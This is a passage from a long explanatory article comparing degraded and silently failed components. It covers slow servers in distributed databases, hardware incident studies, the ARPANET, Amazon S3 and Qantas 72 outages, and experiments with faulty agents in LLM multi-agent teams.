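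They blame the loss on the clients' software, which checks a connection by sending a short test message. A mildly slow follower still answers, so the client stays with it. The other servers may be able to detect the slow follower, but they have no way to notify the client.

One slow server in three can reduce a cluster's throughput by more than a third because clients wait for it. Suppose a client sends requests to three servers in turn, waiting for each answer before it sends the next request. If each server takes 1 millisecond, three requests take 3 milliseconds. If one server takes 9 milliseconds instead, three requests take 11 milliseconds, and the client completes 73% fewer requests in the same time. If that server crashed and the client skipped it, each request would still take 1 millisecond, provided the other two servers could handle the extra load.

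*Operation-Type-Aware Client Routing for Leader-Based Consensus Datastores* (2026) tested almost this case by adding 8 milliseconds of delay to one etcd follower. The standard client would keep sending it a third of all reads. An improved client sent it only 0.5%, and delays fell sharply. The paper also shows that a crash can do lasting harm if clients don't look for the replacement server. When the researchers killed the leader 30 seconds into a 90-second test, a client that had looked up the leader's address only at the start kept sending its changes to the dead machine and never recovered.

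A slow follower can even slow down clients that never contact it. Do et al. connected a client to a healthy ZooKeeper server and slowed the network card of another follower. After about 100 seconds, throughput fell from 90 requests a second to 3. The leader was queuing changes that the slow follower had yet to receive, and the queue gradually filled the leader's memory until the leader crashed. Under a new leader, throughput rose to 13 requests a second. It stayed that low because the slow follower was still a member of the cluster and the new leader kept trying to send it the backlog.

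In a 30-second version of the experiment, the slow follower appeared harmless. A short test can therefore miss this kind of fault, no matter how many times researchers repeat it.

For comparison, Do also crashed machines and disks across Hadoop, HDFS, ZooKeeper, Cassandra and HBase. In *Slowlock*, Luu interprets the resulting charts as showing that degraded hardware usually slowed the system much more than failed hardware did. Some operations became faster after a disk failed, because the system had one fewer copy to write.

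Cassandra was affected least in those tests, slowing by a factor of about two in its less strict modes, which don't wait for every copy. It handles reads and writes in separate queues, so stuck writes don't block reads, and it stops waiting for an unresponsive machine after ten seconds. But Lu and colleagues found that a delay of just 10 milliseconds reduced the throughput of a later version of Cassandra by 70%. One likely reason for the difference is that Do's client connected only to a healthy server, while Lu's clients connected to all of them, including the slow one.

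### How one network card stopped thirty machines

The worst collapse happened in Hadoop, a system that divides large computing jobs among many machines. In a Hadoop job, map tasks each process a piece of the input, and reduce tasks then combine the results. Each machine has a fixed number of slots, each of which runs one task at a time. If a task falls well behind the others in its job, Hadoop starts a backup copy on another machine.

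Do ran a workload based on Facebook's on 30 machines, one of which had a degraded network card. A healthy cluster finished about 170 jobs an hour. With the one bad card, the rate fell to about 1 job an hour within roughly four hours. The collapse happened in stages:

1. A map task ran on the machine with the slow card. It read its input from the machine's own disk, so it finished on time and nothing looked wrong.
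2. The job's reduce tasks, on healthy machines, all had to fetch that task's results through the slow card. They were all equally late, so none fell behind the others and Hadoop started no backups.
3. Each reduce task held its slot while it waited.
4. New jobs also needed data from the slow machine, and their tasks got stuck in the same way until the healthy machines had no free slots.

Only a small share of tasks has to get stuck for this to happen. In one of Do's tests, reduce tasks that should have taken 40 seconds took 1,200. At that rate, one stuck task in 30 would occupy a slot for longer than the other 29 combined.

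Even when Hadoop starts a backup task, the backup may fetch its data from the same slow machine. In an experiment by Do et al., only some of a job's reduce tasks needed the slow machine's results. Hadoop correctly detected that those tasks were late and restarted them elsewhere, but the new copies got stuck too. Rerunning the map task that had produced the results would have solved the problem, but Hadoop had recorded it as finished.

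If the machine had died, the reduce tasks could not have kept waiting for it indefinitely. *PBSE* (Suminto, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) tested the claim about degraded components directly, as the e-puck trials did, by comparing a slow machine with a dead one in runs of 150 jobs on 15 machines. When one machine's network card was slowed to a thousandth of its normal speed, the longest job took 6,004 seconds, or an hour and 40 minutes. With one machine dead, the jobs finished about as quickly as on a healthy cluster.

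However, the harm depends on which tasks the slow machine runs. In Do's experiments, Hadoop coped well when the machine with the slow card ran only reduce tasks, because those tasks fell behind the others and backups took over. Detecting the slow card can also remove much of the harm. Suminto and colleagues changed Hadoop so that tasks reported the speed of each data transfer instead of a single progress score. Hadoop could then identify the slow card and avoid it, which greatly shortened the longest jobs.

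### Why the built-in defences did not act

All six systems that Lu and colleagues studied already had ways to detect slowness, but they relied on fixed time limits, most of them generous. CockroachDB logs a warning if a disk write takes 5 seconds and kills the process at 20. Kafka waits 30 seconds before retrying a request. HDFS sends data in 64-kilobyte pieces and, in the version that Do tested, allowed 60 seconds for each. A network card could therefore slow to about one kilobyte a second without HDFS switching to another machine.

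HBase has a defence against slow machines. It logs each change and counts a log write as slow if it takes more than 100 milliseconds. If it counts more than 100 slow writes in a minute, or if one write takes more than 10 seconds, it starts a new log on randomly chosen machines, which may avoid the slow one. Lu and colleagues delayed one machine's network traffic by a second for a minute. HBase lost more than 98% of its throughput but recorded only 32 slow writes, so the defence never started.

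The rule fails because a slow system completes fewer writes. If writes go one at a time and each takes longer than 0.6 seconds, fewer than 100 can finish in a minute. Delays between 0.6 and 10 seconds would therefore trigger neither of HBase's limits, although they are long enough to cripple the database.

Response-time measurements can mislead operators for the same reason. In one test, 90 seconds of slow running produced 900 measurements, while 10 seconds of normal running produced 300,000. Only 0.3% of the measurements came from the slow period, so the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, looked normal. Operators would have seen the problem immediately by measuring throughput.

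Developers' tests were unlikely to expose these gaps. They typically paused a program for longer than the limit and checked that the alarm went off. This checks the alarm but not whether the limit is sensible. Even Copilot, a research protocol designed to tolerate one slow machine, has this weakness. It runs two leaders so that one can take over the other's work, but the faster leader first waits 10 milliseconds. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a delay of just 0.1 milliseconds reduced Copilot's throughput by 35%.

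### Shorter limits and shutting machines down

Shortening the limits can reduce the loss of throughput, but a cluster tuned for one workload can still fail under a heavier one. Lu and colleagues tried 7,776 combinations of HBase settings against a network delay of 100 milliseconds, which took 540 hours of machine time. The best combination reduced the loss of throughput from 98% to 27%. They tested that combination on 18 workloads with different mixes of reading and writing and different numbers of clients. In 11 of them, all heavier than the one they had tuned for, the cluster failed completely at least once. Under the worst of these workloads, it failed in 35 of 50 runs.

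The shorter limits also caught machines that were merely busy. In HBase, badly chosen limits could be worse than the original fault, because they could completely stop a cluster that would otherwise have kept working slowly.

Lu and colleagues had more success with a limit that adjusts itself. Their software compares each log write with recent ones and checks whether writes are also becoming less frequent, which helps it distinguish a slow machine from a sudden rush of work. They compared it with restarting the slow machine's software and with shutting the machine down, again with a 100-millisecond delay in HBase:

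| Response to the slow machine | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 97% |
| Shut it down | 54% |
| Restart its software | 38% |
| Use the self-adjusting limit to start a new log | 32% |

The first two rows are this study's closest comparison of a slow machine with a silent one. Throughput was clearly higher with the silent machine, but it still fell by more than half. Slowness does so much harm in HBase partly because a single server handles each range of data. According to Do, HBase reassigns a range only if its server dies, so clients have to keep using a slow server.

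The self-adjusting limit did even better because it moved the log and kept the machine. It also caused no cluster failures under the workloads where the tuned settings had failed. But it didn't help when clients only read data, because it monitored only writes.

Some systems already shut down slow components. CockroachDB does this under its 20-second rule, and Lu and colleagues found in their tests that etcd killed a persistently slow server after a few minutes. They support the practice with reservations, because a shutdown can set off further failures, as in the Azure case.

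### Larger clusters, other faults and wrong answers

It is unclear how far these results apply to large data centres. Lu and colleagues repeated some tests on 10 and 20 machines and found the same general patterns, but their figures for etcd are inconsistent. For ten machines and a 100-millisecond delay, they report a 51% loss with a slow leader in one passage, but 8% with a slow leader and 51% with a slow follower in another. The larger tests therefore don't settle whether a slow leader or a slow follower does more harm. In a cluster of thousands of machines, one slow machine may have little effect, or it may delay more healthy machines.

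Percentages can also exaggerate the harm. With a 10-millisecond network delay, etcd lost 7% of its throughput on machines with one processor core and 72% on machines with five. The five-core machines normally answered in about 10 milliseconds, compared with 74 for the one-core machines, so the same delay made up a much larger share of their response time. If throughput is inversely proportional to response time, the five-core cluster still did about twice as much work as the one-core cluster under the delay.

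The researchers also chose the faults, mostly steady delays or steady packet loss lasting a few minutes. They kept the machines busy, which leaves little spare capacity to hide a fault. Real slowdowns may come and go, or last for months before anyone finds the cause. *Ambulance* (2026) describes databases that stop for seconds or minutes while they clear unused memory, long enough for the other machines to elect a new leader.

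Tests that measure only throughput also miss wrong answers, because they count them as completed work. Dong and colleagues studied 48 software failures that slow hardware had caused in five systems. In about a fifth of them, data was missing or inconsistent and no error was reported. They also deliberately slowed individual operations and found a bug that made Kafka treat a message channel as created when it wasn't.

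## Records from data centres, networks and aircraft

Unlike experiments, records of real faults can show how often machines degrade in ordinary use and how long it takes anyone to notice. But they include only the faults that somebody noticed and thought worth writing down.

### Slow hardware that engineers remembered

*Fail-slow at Scale*, by Gunawi and colleagues, covers 114 reports of slow hardware from seven companies, four universities and three national laboratories. Engineers found the slow part within minutes in 1% of cases, hours in 10%, days in 11%, weeks in 18% and months in 23%. The time was unknown in the remaining 37%. Where the time is known, about two-thirds of the searches took weeks or months, whereas missed heartbeats usually reveal a crashed machine within seconds.

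In one of the reports, a network card slowed from 1 gigabit per second to 1 kilobit per second, a millionth of its normal speed. This slowed 100 machines, for the same reason as in the Hadoop experiment.

Finding the cause often takes so long because it lies outside the slow part. In one case a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. In another, which took months to explain, some programs drew so much power that other machines in the rack ran short and slowed down until those programs finished. A manufacturer spent months failing to reproduce a slowdown at sea level because the hardware slowed only at high altitude. At one data centre, drives kept disconnecting and reconnecting because an operator rocking in an office chair bumped against them.

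Many of the slow parts were slow because they were repairing their own errors. Memory corrects flipped bits, disks retry failed reads, and network software resends lost packets. Nobody notices the time this takes until errors become so common that the repairs determine how fast the part runs.

In some of the reports, a part that stopped working slowed others down, which complicates the comparison between degraded and silent components. For example, a dead power supply halved the speed of a machine's processors because the backup supply couldn't deliver enough power.

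The percentages describe memorable incidents, which may differ a lot from slow hardware in general. Engineers wrote the reports from memory, and they remembered the incidents because the effects had been severe. Each institution also reported each cause only once, however often it had occurred. A slow disk that somebody replaced in ten minutes is less memorable, so the collection probably overstates how long it usually takes to find the slow part. But it also leaves out slow parts that nobody ever found, and Gunawi and colleagues believe there were many. They had no hardware performance logs from which to count slow faults, which they consider less frequent than complete failures.

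### Slow machines in AI training

Newer studies count jobs instead of relying on people's recollections. Companies train large language models on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) that wait for one another at every step, so one slow GPU can hold up the rest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow components affected 59% of the jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by an average of 35%.

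*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) used recorded timings to simulate how fast each job would have run if no part had lagged. By that measure, lagging parts slowed 42.5% of the jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU time. Most of the delay came from uneven division of work and from pauses while programs cleared unused memory, rather than from broken hardware.

By contrast, every job that ran at less than a third of its proper speed was a large one, and fewer than 3% of its workers caused the delay. Those workers were mostly slow at calculating rather than communicating, so the researchers suspect faulty or misconfigured servers.

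In this setting, a dead GPU stops the whole job until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. If a crash sets the job back one hour, including the lost work, a slow GPU that makes every step take a third longer wastes as much time in four hours, and it keeps wasting a quarter of the job's time until somebody finds it.

Slow machines can be hard to find. *From Detection to Recovery* describes operators who ran 504 GPUs without measuring the speed of each training step, so they identified slow machines only when they noticed that some sessions ran slower than others. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that these slowdowns come and go unpredictably, so brief measurements can miss them.

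*Guard* (2026) describes a system that monitors thousands of GPUs during training and separately tests individual machines, including some whose faults the standard tests often miss. The system made training steps up to 70% more efficient and cut the variation in speed between runs from 20% to 1%. This drop suggests that a few bad machines had caused most of the variation.

### When the monitor and the user disagree

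In a gray failure, users notice a problem that the monitoring misses, which Li and Huang call "differential observability". *Fail-slow at Scale* shows how this can happen with an incident in which a network lost 40% of its large packets but none of its small ones. A monitor that tested the connection with small packets would have found no fault, while any program sending large amounts of data would have had trouble.

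The opposite can also happen, as when a monitor reports a dead server but users notice nothing because a redundant server has taken over as intended.

Li and Huang argue that gray failures tend to cause major cloud breakdowns because operators can replace only the components they know are broken. If they are right, the danger comes as much from the monitoring as from the fault. In the Cloudflare outage, for instance, a check on the servers' real traffic might have caught the faulty switch.

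The explanation is based on case studies from Microsoft's Azure cloud, not on a count of all Azure's faults. Azure's engineers have applied it by comparing observations of the same fault from different components, instead of relying on just one component.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

A processor can also run at full speed and pass its health checks while getting some calculations wrong. In 2021, engineers at Google and at Meta separately reported that a small number of processors in their data centres did this in ordinary use. Error-correcting codes in memory don't help much, because they detect changes to stored data, not errors in the calculations that produced it.

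AI training has made these silent errors more visible. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports figures published by two companies. Meta blamed silent errors for six unplanned stops in 54 days while training a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, or about one stop every nine days. Google estimated that a silent error occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini. If all of Meta's GPUs ran throughout, there was one stop for every 390 years or so of a single GPU's operation, so somebody with one GPU would almost certainly never see one.

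Meta's count includes only the silent errors that somebody eventually traced, so the true number could be higher. *LLM-PRISM* also points out that training pushes hardware close to its limits, which can expose defects that the manufacturer's tests missed.

When a GPU fails during training, engineers lose some time and resume from a saved copy of the model. A GPU that miscalculates can introduce errors into the model while the job keeps running. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that the errors with the largest immediate effect aren't necessarily the most harmful. Some fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage.

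The immediate effect of a flipped bit depends partly on which bit it is. Computers commonly store a number such as 0.5 in 32 bits, some of which set its size and the rest its exact value. If the last bit flips, 0.5 changes by about 0.00000006. If the top bit of the part that sets the size flips, 0.5 becomes about 170 trillion trillion trillion. An error that large is likely to disrupt training at once and give someone a reason to investigate, while a modest error repeated over many steps gives no such warning.

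Researchers rarely get to train models on faulty hardware, so most of this evidence comes from fault injection. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated intermittent errors, like those that changes in temperature or workload might cause, and found that the harm depended on the bit, the type of calculation and the stage of training. In *TrainSDC*'s tests, frequent errors kept unprotected training from converging, but training with the paper's protection still worked.

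*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used real machines that had failed a cloud operator's tests instead of simulating faults. Such machines are better evidence than simulations of how broken processors behave, but they may be worse than the faulty ones that pass the tests and stay in service.

### The ARPANET, October 1980

The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, connected its users' computers through smaller machines called nodes. For several hours on 27 October 1980, hardly any node could communicate reliably with any other. In *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, Rosen (1981) traced the outage to three copies of one status message.

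At least once a minute, each node sent out a message listing its neighbours and the delays on its lines. Every node that received the message passed it on to all its own neighbours, so it reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. The messages were numbered from 0 to 63, then started again at 0. A node treated one number as later than another if it was fewer than 32 steps ahead, counting round from 63 to 0 if necessary. If the gap was exactly 32, the node treated the larger number as later.

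Rosen's reconstruction of the failure runs as follows:

1. Node 50 sent out a status message numbered 44, which is 101100 in binary.
2. Node 50 or its neighbour, node 29, had to send the message again and rebuilt it from a table in memory. Both had faulty hardware, and node 29 was dropping bits. One lost bit turned 44 into 40 (101000), and another turned 40 into 8 (001000).
3. The messages carried a checksum, a number calculated from their contents that reveals any change on the way. The table had no such protection at the moment it was used, so the altered copies looked valid.
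4. By the nodes' rule, 44 was later than 40, 40 was later than 8, and 8 was later than 44. Each copy therefore replaced another as the newest, and every node kept passing all three on.
5. The nodes spent most of their processing time and memory on these messages. They could no longer handle the short greetings that neighbours used to test their lines, so they declared working lines dead.

Restarting a node didn't help, because its neighbours sent it the same three messages again. Within an hour, the staff worked out a remedy, which was to make every node ignore messages from node 50. Applying it took several more hours, because most nodes were unattended and the staff could reach them only through the network that had failed.

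If the node that dropped the bits had halted at the first dropped bit, it could not have sent the altered copies. Halting later would not have helped, because node 50's messages kept circulating during the outage even though node 50 was already off the network. A faulty component has to stop sending before its errors spread, and the other components have to stop using what it has already sent.

Rosen's account suggests that an early halt would have prevented the outage. The nodes had a hardware check that should have caught a single dropped bit and halted the machine. The operators had switched it off because most of its alarms seemed to be false and somebody had to restart the node on site after each halt. Their decision may have been reasonable, because this was the first such problem in a year and a half of using the routing method, and the check would have halted many healthy nodes to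 prevent it.

Rosen wanted future nodes to take themselves out of service when one process used too many resources. If all the nodes had done so together, he argues, restarting them would have cleared the problem at once. The immediate fix was a small change so that a number exactly 32 steps ahead would no longer count as later. Under that rule, 40 would not have replaced 8, breaking the cycle.

He inferred what happened from the three numbers and the faults in the two nodes, since nobody saw the bits disappear. He considered whether the original number was 8 and the hardware had added bits, but dropped bits were far more common.

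### Amazon S3, July 2008

Amazon S3 stores files for other companies' websites and software. On 20 July 2008 it failed for about eight hours (Claburn, 2008, *Amazon S3 Crash Raises Doubts Among Cloud Customers*). The cause resembled that of the ARPANET failure. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), a handful of messages between servers each had a single wrong bit. The servers could still read them, but the information in them was false.

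S3's servers shared information about the state of the system through a "gossip" protocol, in which each server passes on information it has received from others. Two servers had to finish gossiping before one could pass a customer's request to the other. Once the false information had spread, many servers were spending almost all their time on gossip and an unusually large number failed during it, so few custome​rs' requests got through.

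Amazon used checksums to protect customers' files but not these gossip messages. According to the trade news site Data Center Knowledge, single-bit corruption had also caused problems at S3 a month earlier, when one load balancer damaged customers' data. Amazon responded to that incident by watching more closely for corrupted customer data, which would not have caught errors in the gossip.

The engineers' first attempts to reduce the load did nothing. After almost two hours, they decided to stop all communication between servers, clear the system's stored state and start again. The European site returned to normal at 3:10 p.m. Pacific time, and the larger American one at 4:58 p.m.

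A server that had failed completely would probably have gone unnoticed, because S3 used the gossip partly to route requests around failed servers. McHugh's *Amazon S3 Architecting for Resiliency in the Face of Failures* lists the loss of a single machine among the failures that everybody should expect. Amazon's statement supports this conclusion only indirectly, since it doesn't identify what corrupted the messages or describe what would have happened if the source of the corruption had stopped working.

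A better indication is Amazon's remedy, which was to add checksums to the gossip messages between S3 servers so that servers would record and reject corrupted ones. Rejecting a corrupted message leaves the server without that message, which makes sense only if S3 copes better with missing messages than with wrong ones.

The length of the outage is weaker evidence, because almost six and a half of the eight hours came after the engineers had decided to shut everything down. Any fault that forced a full restart, including a complete power failure, would have caused much of that delay. Amazon also changed the system so that a full restart would be faster.

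Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* uses the S3 outage to explain why a backup may not help against corruption. If a program regularly copies its working data to a backup that is ready to take over, any corruption is copied too, and the backup soon fails in the same way. The article recommends sending as little information between components as possible, since any extra information is another way for errors to spread.

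### Qantas flight 72, October 2008

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dive to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which send measurements such as airspeed, altitude and the aircraft's motion to the flight computers.

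For most measurements, the A330's flight computers used the median of the three units' values. For the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, they used the average of units 1 and 2 because of where the three sensors sat on the aircraft. If either value differed too much from the others, the computers kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next values as valid.

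The flaw was in that last step. If one false spike triggered the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended, the computers accepted the second one. Unit 1 had been sending spikes for two minutes, and the computers had filtered out almost all of them. Then a spike of 50.6 degrees was present as a wait ended, and it raised the average to 26 degrees. An aircraft at a true angle that high needs to lower its nose, so the computers commanded a dive. The thermometer stuck at 50 caused much the same error in a heating controller, and in both cases using the median would have excluded the false reading.

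The command lasted less than two seconds, but according to the ATSB it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone, which made the injuries much worse.

The same model of unit also has a fault that makes it go silent, which its manufacturer calls "dozing". This allows an unusually direct comparison:

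| | Sends false spikes | Dozes and sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Three in 128 million hours of operation | About 100 a year in 2008 and 2009, and probably many more |
| Effect on the flight controls | Two dives on one flight, none on the other two | None |
| People injured | At least 119 | None |
| What clears the fault | Switching the unit off and on | Switching the unit off and on |

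The ATSB calls dozing benign because the aircraft loses only one of its three sources of data. Had unit 1 dozed on flight 72, the aircraft would almost certainly have flown on normally with the other two. The degraded condition did more harm in total than dozing, even though it was far rarer. Of the incidents here, flight 72 has the official report that most clearly supports the claim that degraded components can be more dangerous than failed ones.

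All of that harm, however, came from one flight, and it required both the faulty unit and the flaw in the flight computers, which Airbus has since corrected. The smaller Airbus A320 could carry the same model of unit, but its computers processed the angle of attack differently and were never vulnerable. Investigators couldn't establish what caused the spikes or the dozing, or whether the two were related.

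The other two flights show how much luck was involved. In September 2006, the same unit sent spikes for half an hour on the same aircraft without affecting its flight path. The warnings stopped after the crew eventually switched off the part that supplied air data. In December 2008, a crew following a new procedure switched that part off after 28 seconds and landed safely. That fits the idea that sending no data is safer than sending false data, but it doesn't prove that switching off the part prevented a dive, because no false angle of attack had appeared by then.

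During flight 72, unit 1 produced incorrect measurements of the aircraft's motion as well as false air data. It marked almost all of the motion measurements as invalid but sent out the false air data as valid, and the air data caused the dives. An incorrect value does much less damage when it is marked as invalid, because other components can then ignore it.

### A Boeing 777 sensor that came back into use

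Three years earlier, on 1 August 2005, a different fault affected a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur. As the aircraft climbed through 38,000 feet, its instruments warned that it was flying both too fast and too slowly. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

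ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traced the upset back to a sensor failure four years earlier. The 777 has one main air data unit, which measures acceleration with six accelerometers. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began producing falsely high values. The unit stopped using it and recorded the fault. But the software had a hidden error: it didn't check that record after the power was switched off and on. When accelerometer 6 failed in 2005, the unit excluded it and started using accelerometer 5 again.

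For four years, the flight controls received no data from the broken sensor, and it did no harm. It became dangerous when the unit started using its output again. If accelerometer 5 had stopped producing any output in 2001, there would have been no high values for the unit to use.

The official report offers some support for that answer. Most failed accelerometers of this kind output zero. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had reportedly sent out false data. But four cases are few, and an output of zero is still a reading. It indicates no acceleration, which is wrong during a turn but close to right in steady flight, so such a sensor may be harmless partly because its false reading is usually plausible.

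The flight computers compared the main unit's values with those of a separate backup unit and took a middle value, which made the aircraft's first movement less severe. Boeing's tests had suggested that the main unit could never send out such false values, which made the comparison seem unnecessary, but Boeing had kept it.

Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, argue that redundancy had hidden the fault from the people who could have removed it. Maintenance staff could see a message about an internal failure, but the rules didn't require them to replace the unit until a more serious warning appeared. Boeing told investigators that airlines decided this on economic rather than safety grounds. The pilots had seen no warning of the 2001 failure. They also had no checklist for unreliable airspeed. Other Boeing types had one, but the 777's redundancy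 was supposed to make it unnecessary.

Johnson and Holloway object to hiding the use of backups, because each spare that takes over without anyone's knowledge leaves the system closer to failure while it still appears healthy. They don't conclude that redundancy is a mistake, since the backup unit helped to save the flight.

### Faults that leave no report

Incident reports over-represent dramatic cases, and a crash usually goes unreported if redundancy prevents an outage. Suppose a company has 1,000 crashes a year, of which 1% cause an outage, and 50 partial failures, of which 20% do. Its reports will cover ten outages of each kind. Anyone who read only those reports would think crashes and partial failures equally dangerous, although a partial failure is twenty times as likely to cause an outage.

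The bias can also work the other way. Suppose another 5,000 parts degraded so slightly that nobody noticed. The files would look the same, but only about 0.2% of partial failures would have caused an outage, so they would be less dangerous than crashes on average. Nobody can tell these situations apart without counting the harmless faults of both kinds.

The A330 investigation came closest to doing that. The unit's manufacturer normally heard about a fault only if an airline sent the unit back, and airlines had been told to keep a dozing unit if it passed a test on the aircraft. The unit also overwrote its record of a dozing event after about a week. The figure of 100 a year comes from searching the memories of units that airlines had returned for any reason, so it is almost certainly too low. A higher figure would make silent failures look even safer, since more of them would have happened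 without causing more harm.

Harmless cases of false data could have gone unnoticed, so Airbus searched its database of fault reports for other flights that matched the pattern of the three known ones. It found one candidate, which turned out to be unrelated.

Investigators also have little reason to study a fault when redundancy has kept it from causing harm. After the 2006 flight, maintenance staff tested the faulty unit, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. The ATSB considers this reasonable, because single units fail fairly often and usually without consequences. The unit was still on the aircraft two years later, when the aircraft operated flight 72.

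## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can't repeat flight 72 with a dead sensor in place of the faulty one, but they can easily give a team of AI agents the same task twice, with one member giving wrong answers the first time and staying silent the second. Very few have done this. Most published tests compare a team that has one wrong agent with a healthy team, which shows that wrong answers do harm but not whether silence would do less.

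### How a wrong message travels

Suppose a team of agents is writing a company's financial summary, and one of them misreads revenue of $2.3 million as $3.2 million. What happens next depends on who reads that agent's messages. Four arrangements are common:

| Arrangement | How it works | One member is wrong | One member is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | Every later agent builds on the $3.2 million | The work stops there |
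| Hierarchy | A manager hands out tasks and collects the results | The manager may catch the mistake if another worker's figures disagree | The manager can give the task to another worker |
| All-to-all debate | Agents read one another's answers and revise their own, for several rounds | The others may correct the figure or adopt it | The others debate without that member |
| Independent work with a vote | Agents work alone and a program counts their answers | The team has one wrong vote | The team has one vote fewer |

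In theory, a silent agent does less harm than one that gives wrong output in every arrangement except the chain, provided that somebody notices the silence. The agent's position also matters, because a manager in a hierarchy misdirects everyone if it is wrong and leaves everyone idle if it is silent.

### One faulty agent in six kinds of team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member faulty in each of six existing team designs: two chains, two hierarchies and two "flat" teams whose members all talk to each other. The teams had two to five members and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The teams wrote programs, solved trick arithmetic questions, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better.

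The researchers either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to spot, or intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the hierarchies lost an average of 5.5 points, the flat teams 10.5 and the chains 23.7.

That order held for both models and both methods, but the sizes of the losses are less certain. The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchies' losses under the two methods as 12.1% and 9.2%, which can't average 5.5%. The teams also differed in more than structure. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing the program, whereas in one of the hierarchies it was one of two debaters working on the same problem, and a judge produced the final answer. The hierarchies' advantage may therefore come as much from a second worker as from a manager. Huang and colleagues similarly attribute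 it to the agent at the top seeing several versions of the answer.

Errors by an agent that gave instructions did more harm than errors by an agent that carried them out. One chain of agents scored 22.0 on programming when its product manager was faulty and 26.8 when its programmer was faulty.

As with slow leaders in etcd, a worse fault sometimes did less harm. When the share of wrong lines in a faulty message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six teams wrote better programs, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Syntax errors also did less harm than errors that let the code run but made it do the wrong thing. In one case, an injected mistake helped because a teammate spotted it and asked for a fix, and the programmer corrected both that mistake and an older one that nobody had noticed. However, a comment claiming that a bug had been fixed could mislead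 all six teams into accepting code that was still wrong.

Huang and colleagues did not test teams in which the faulty agent was silent. The closest substitute is their test of a single agent working alone. Healthy teams scored about 5 points higher than the single agent on average, while a faulty member lowered a team's score by 11 to 18 points. By these averages, a team with a faulty member scored 6 to 13 points lower than one healthy agent alone.

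Switching off only the faulty agent could have been worse than leaving it running. One chain's programming score fell from 76.2 to 40.9 when its programming agent's messages contained errors. If that agent had stopped instead and no other agent had taken over, the chain would have produced no programs and scored zero.

### Random answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, tested a different fault. In each round of a debate, every agent had a probability *p* of giving a random answer. If *F*(*p*) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

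*R* = (1 / *F*(0)) × the integral of *F*(*p*) from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1

A team that never lost accuracy would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero as *p* rose to 1 would score 0.5.

The researchers connected agents in 30 random networks and asked them for legal chess moves. The teams continued to do much better than a single agent as the error rate rose, and teams with more agents and more links were generally more resilient. Of two teams with the same number of agents and links, the one arranged in layers did better than the one built around a centre.

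Because the measure divides by the team's healthy accuracy, a mediocre team that loses little accuracy can score higher than a good team that loses more but still answers more questions correctly.

Random answers are also a fairly mild fault. On a question with ten options, two random answers agree only 10% of the time, so they tend to scatter instead of forming a majority. They affect a vote more like missing answers than like a mistake that several agents share. *ResMAS* reports no test with agents that gave no answer, so its results can't show how similar the effects of random and missing answers are.

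### How fast errors grow

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error through a team in the way epidemiologists model an infection. In the early stages, the model is approximately

**s**(*t* + 1) = ((1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*) **s**(*t*)

Here **s**(*t*) lists how likely each agent is to hold the error in round *t*, the matrix *A* records who sends messages to whom, and *I* is the identity matrix. *β* measures how readily an error passes along a link, and *δ* how readily an agent drops it. The error grows if *β* times the largest eigenvalue of *A* exceeds *δ*. That eigenvalue measures how strongly the links feed messages back into the group.

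The eigenvalue is 5 for six agents who all talk to each other, and √5, or about 2.2, for a hub that exchanges messages with five others. If agents drop 30% of their errors each round, an error grows when *β* is above 0.06 in the first team and above about 0.13 in the second. In a one-way chain the eigenvalue is zero, because messages never return to earlier agents. An error there can't multiply, but it can still reach every agent further down the chain.

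In the experiments, errors quickly filled the teams with a hub and built up more slowly in the decentralised ones, even though the hub should be the safer design judging by the links alone. In one version of the model, the fitted value of *β* was 0.67 for the hub and 0.37 for the decentralised team, so errors passed along each link more readily in the team with a hub.

This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchies cope best. Both results are possible because a hub can compare several workers' answers but can also send one wrong answer to every agent. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the hub is wrong and how carefully it checks.

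Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) give much larger figures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents, 7.8-fold in debates, 5.1-fold in teams with both a manager and direct contact between workers, and 4.4-fold in teams whose workers communicated only through a manager.

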